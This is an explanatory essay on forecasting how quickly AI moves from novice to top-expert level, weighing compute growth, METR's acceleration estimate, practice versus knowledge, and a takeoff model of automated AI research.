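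AI may take longer to cross the top of the range than the SD model predicts. Redwood Research also considers a model in which each OOM improves AI's rank among professionals 20-fold, so going from 1,000th place to first takes 2.3 OOMs, or 1.9 years. The same climb takes 1.2 years under the SD model. Greenblatt prefers SDs overall, but thinks ranks may fit better near the level of the best humans, because AI has historically progressed more slowly there than the SD model predicts.

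### How fast is effective compute growing now?

The pace of 1.2 OOMs a year is also uncertain. Epoch AI's best guess is that better software alone multiplies effective compute by 10 a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. At 1.2 SDs per OOM, crossing the range would take 14 years with a twofold annual gain and 2.5 years with a fiftyfold one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts the software gain at about sixfold a year, or 0.8 OOMs.

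Bigger training runs seem to have mattered less recently. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and in many cases far fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). backslashN points out in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that this total includes training after the model has learned from text. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities.

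Computation still matters for software progress, because researchers need it for experiments and some improved methods help more at larger scales. Epoch AI cites a comparison between the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and an older design, the LSTM. The Transformer needed 6.3 times less computation in small training runs and 26 times less in runs 30 times as large. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) goes further and assumes that the length of tasks AI can do grows at a rate proportional to the growth rate of computation. If so, halving the growth rate of computation would double the crossing time.

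The best evidence on the current pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. On an index that combines many benchmarks, the models improved 1.9 times as fast as in that earlier period, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026)). When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4.

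METR measured capability rather than effective compute, but the crossing time depends only on SDs gained per year. Greenblatt's figures imply a gain of 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44 SDs a year. Doubling that rate to 2.9 shortens the crossing from 3.5 years to 21 months. METR would not be surprised if the rate had risen by a factor as low as 1.3 or as high as 3, which would give 2.7 years or 14 months. These figures assume that a point on the index is still worth as many SDs as before, which nobody has checked.

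Outsiders can't check much of the estimate either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. An earlier acceleration began in April 2024, when the best score on Epoch AI's index started rising almost twice as fast (Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*).

OpenAI's figures look even more dramatic. Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the company's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025 (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. The test text was OpenAI's own code, so the improvement may be smaller on other subjects.

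Loss is a poor guide to what a finished model can do, so a sevenfold speed-up in loss doesn't mean AI will cross the range in a seventh of the time. Loss doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models attempt tasks and training strengthens whatever worked.

### Bigger brains and broken ones

If differences in the amount of hardware explained most of the gap between novices and experts, scaling should take AI through the range within months. Progress so far has been much slower. On Codeforces, AI took 21 months to go from the bottom 5% to the top 1%, a gain of about 4 SDs. That is 2.3 SDs a year, or about 2 SDs per order of magnitude at Greenblatt's pace. Progress in virology was even slower.

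Size alone also made little difference in the chess networks that play without search. A 30-fold increase in size added 274 points, or around 0.9 SDs per tenfold increase, taking 200 points as one SD.

These results don't rule out an important role for hardware, because good brains may differ from ordinary ones in organisation rather than size. In that case, how fast AI crosses the range would depend on when researchers find better designs, which could happen at irregular intervals. In the study with the LSTM comparison, most of the efficiency gains came from two changes, the move to Transformers and a better balance between model size and data. An AI could stay at the level of a mediocre professional for years and then improve a lot because of one idea.

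If people differ mainly because of faults, hardly anything follows about AI, for the reason Grace gave with her rocket cars. Any crossing time would fit this explanation, so the speed of recent progress is not evidence for or against it.

### Written records and quick feedback

If experts are better mainly because of what they know, AI should improve quickly wherever people have written that knowledge down. A language model can read every textbook on organic chemistry during one training run. AI should improve more slowly on questions where people have written little down, such as why a company's software is structured the way it is, or which of two experiments is worth a year of work.

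Better training data may already account for much of what researchers call algorithmic progress. The language models GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If software improved tenfold a year, the later model's methods would be about a million times as efficient, yet Epoch AI finds that the two designs don't look very different. One likely explanation is that developers replaced raw web pages with carefully filtered text and material written by other models. AI companies now spend billions of dollars on data.

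The physics results fit this explanation fairly well, since models seem far better at adapting published methods than at choosing which questions to ask. Papers contain the calculations that worked and rarely describe the ideas that researchers dropped early on.

Knowledge alone can't easily explain why AI progress in mathematics sped up after 2024, since mathematics books didn't suddenly get better. Practice is a more natural explanation, because reinforcement learning gives models something like deliberate practice.

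Kaplan's figures show how much this practice can add. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index (oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026)). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 also had about the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 did but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3.

On Ho and colleagues' scale, o1 scores 0.51 units higher than GPT-4o, and the best models improve by about 0.55 units a year. So o1's extra training, and the longer thinking it made possible, produced as much improvement as almost a year of normal progress, without visibly improving text prediction.

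If practice separates experts from novices, how fast AI crosses the range depends on how cheap and quick the feedback is. Suppose a skill takes 10,000 attempts to learn. If a computer can mark each attempt in one second, training takes less than three hours. If each attempt is a laboratory experiment that lasts a month, training takes 833 years, or ten months with 1,000 laboratories working at once.

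AI has improved fastest at Go, contest mathematics and programming, where feedback takes almost no effort to get. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They expect AI to transform society, but more gradually than many forecasters do. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of METR's evidence of a recent speed-up also comes from tasks with clear answers, so the doubling may not apply to messier work.

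However, mathematics and programming also have excellent written records, and AI companies have invested heavily in both. To separate the effects of practice and knowledge, researchers need fields that have one without the other. AlphaGo Zero learned Go from quick feedback, without records of human games, and passed the best players within days. This is strong evidence that practice can be enough, at least in a game with simple rules.

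History has rich records and very slow feedback. Models know a huge amount of history, but it is hard to tell whether they match the best historians, because nobody can quickly judge an original interpretation of the French Revolution. Slow feedback makes a field hard to train on and to benchmark, so some of the apparent gap may be a problem of measurement.

### Can knowledge make up for weak learning?

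Some people who discussed Yudkowsky's retraction think he was wrong about the pace but may still be right about brains. One of them suggested that performance depends on both intelligence and knowledge, and that a great deal of knowledge can make up for mediocre intelligence. Language models need many more examples than people do to learn a new concept, but they have been trained on so much text, including an enormous number of worked solutions, that they can compete with people who learn far better.

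This would slow the crossing if knowledge brings diminishing returns. Suppose performance rises by one SD each time a model learns ten times as much. The model would then have to learn 100,000 times as much to gain 5 SDs. A better learner could gain some of those SDs by understanding the same books more deeply. So small differences between brains could still separate an ordinary person from a genius, and an AI that improved in the same way could cross that gap quickly.

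Models do store far more facts than any person, and game-playing programs have needed many more games than their human rivals, which fits the idea that knowledge is standing in for intelligence. But the model that improved at mathematics after a change to only 252 numbers shows that not every gain requires vast new knowledge, and models have also proved theorems that nobody had written down. The person who suggested the idea saw a deeper problem with it. Intelligence might largely consist of knowing how to solve problems, in which case it makes little sense to say that knowledge is standing in for it.

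A better test would be to give people and models the same short introduction to a new field and compare how much they learn. If the models do badly, the explanation probably holds for them, and better learning methods could let them cross the rest of the range much faster than they have so far.

### Is expert data the bottleneck?

Another defence of the original chart is that language models learn by imitation. A model is trained to predict what people wrote, so it quickly reaches the level of ordinary writing, which is abundant on the internet. Writing at the level of the best experts is much rarer. If a model trains on 10 trillion words and one in 100,000 comes from a leading researcher's best work, it has only 100 million such words to learn from. Progress would then slow just above the level of the average person, even if the distance from there to Einstein is short.

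On this view, AI crosses the human range slowly because it is trained on human text. An AI that learned in some other way might cross the whole range in one training run, as AlphaGo Zero did at Go.

Greenblatt replied that progress hasn't slowed. The length of tasks that models can complete has grown steadily since before GPT-4, and if anything has grown faster since developers stopped relying mainly on larger pretraining runs. Performance also rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of computation, with no bend where the supply of expert writing should run out.

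His opponent answered that this was the wrong comparison, because a single training run takes a model from random numbers to roughly human ability in months, and each further step then takes new research. As another commenter noticed, the two hardly disagree about the growth rates. The opponent is describing progress within a training run, and Greenblatt is describing progress from one model to the next. A forecast of when AI will reach expert level depends on progress between models, so Greenblatt's evidence is more relevant.

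Ho and colleagues also found steady progress, using a method that doesn't assume it. They combined results from 38 benchmarks and 179 models with the equation

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0% to 100%. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The calculation used no information about dates or computation, yet the best models' capability rose in a nearly straight line. Each year's gain goes with roughly a 7.6-fold increase in the length of task that models can complete.

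A shortage of expert writing should have slowed progress, but progress has sped up since then, at least where reinforcement learning can replace that writing. A model that can check its own proofs doesn't need to imitate a better mathematician. In fields without such checks, models may still learn best from experts' work, and the argument from imitation could well be right for those fields.

### How judgement affects the forecast

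The gain per OOM also strongly affects forecasts of what happens once AI automates AI research. The AI Futures Project's quantitative model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), distinguishes coding from "research taste", the judgement a researcher uses to choose directions, select experiments and learn from the results. Once AI can write all the code, a company's computers still limit how many experiments it can run, so further progress depends mostly on choosing better ones.

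In the model, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher. That percentile is 3.1 SDs above the median, so each SD multiplies the value by 3.7^(1/3.1) ≈ 1.5. If a tenfold increase in effective compute moves an AI up by 1.2 SDs, its experiments would become about 1.7 times as valuable. They would become about 4 times as valuable if it moves up by 3.3 SDs, and 13 times if it moves up by 6.

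Better judgement improves the software, which raises effective compute, which improves judgement again. Meanwhile, the easy ideas run out. If judgement improves fast enough to outweigh this, each doubling of research speed takes less time than the last, even with no extra computers. In the median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before, but doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations.

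A simplified version of the model shows how sensitive this is. Let m be the number of times judgement doubles for each doubling of effective compute, and let β measure how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of computers, the time each doubling takes, relative to the one before, is

2^(β/m − 1).

For this to equal 1.2, β/m has to be about 1.26. The table keeps β fixed and changes only how fast judgement improves, assuming the first doubling takes a year.

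| Improvement in judgement per OOM, compared with the median case | Each doubling takes | Time for five doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Half as much | 2.9 times as long as the last | over 100 years |
| The same | 1.2 times as long | 7.4 years |
| 26% more | as long as the last | 5 years |
| Twice as much | 0.77 times as long | 3.2 years |

The slow cases exaggerate the delay because they leave out companies' continued purchases of computers, which the full model includes. Still, a 26% change in SDs per OOM is enough to remove the slowdown, and estimates of this number differ by a factor of five. AI Futures Project has already changed its forecasts because of this number. In its previous model, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last. The current model is slower mostly because it uses a lower estimate of how quickly AI's judgement improves.

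AI Futures Project based the new estimate on how quickly AI has moved through the human range on a variety of measures. If practice with quick feedback drove much of that progress, the estimate may be too high for research judgement, because it can take months to find out whether a research direction was good. AI could shorten the wait by running many small experiments, but only if their results predict those of large ones.
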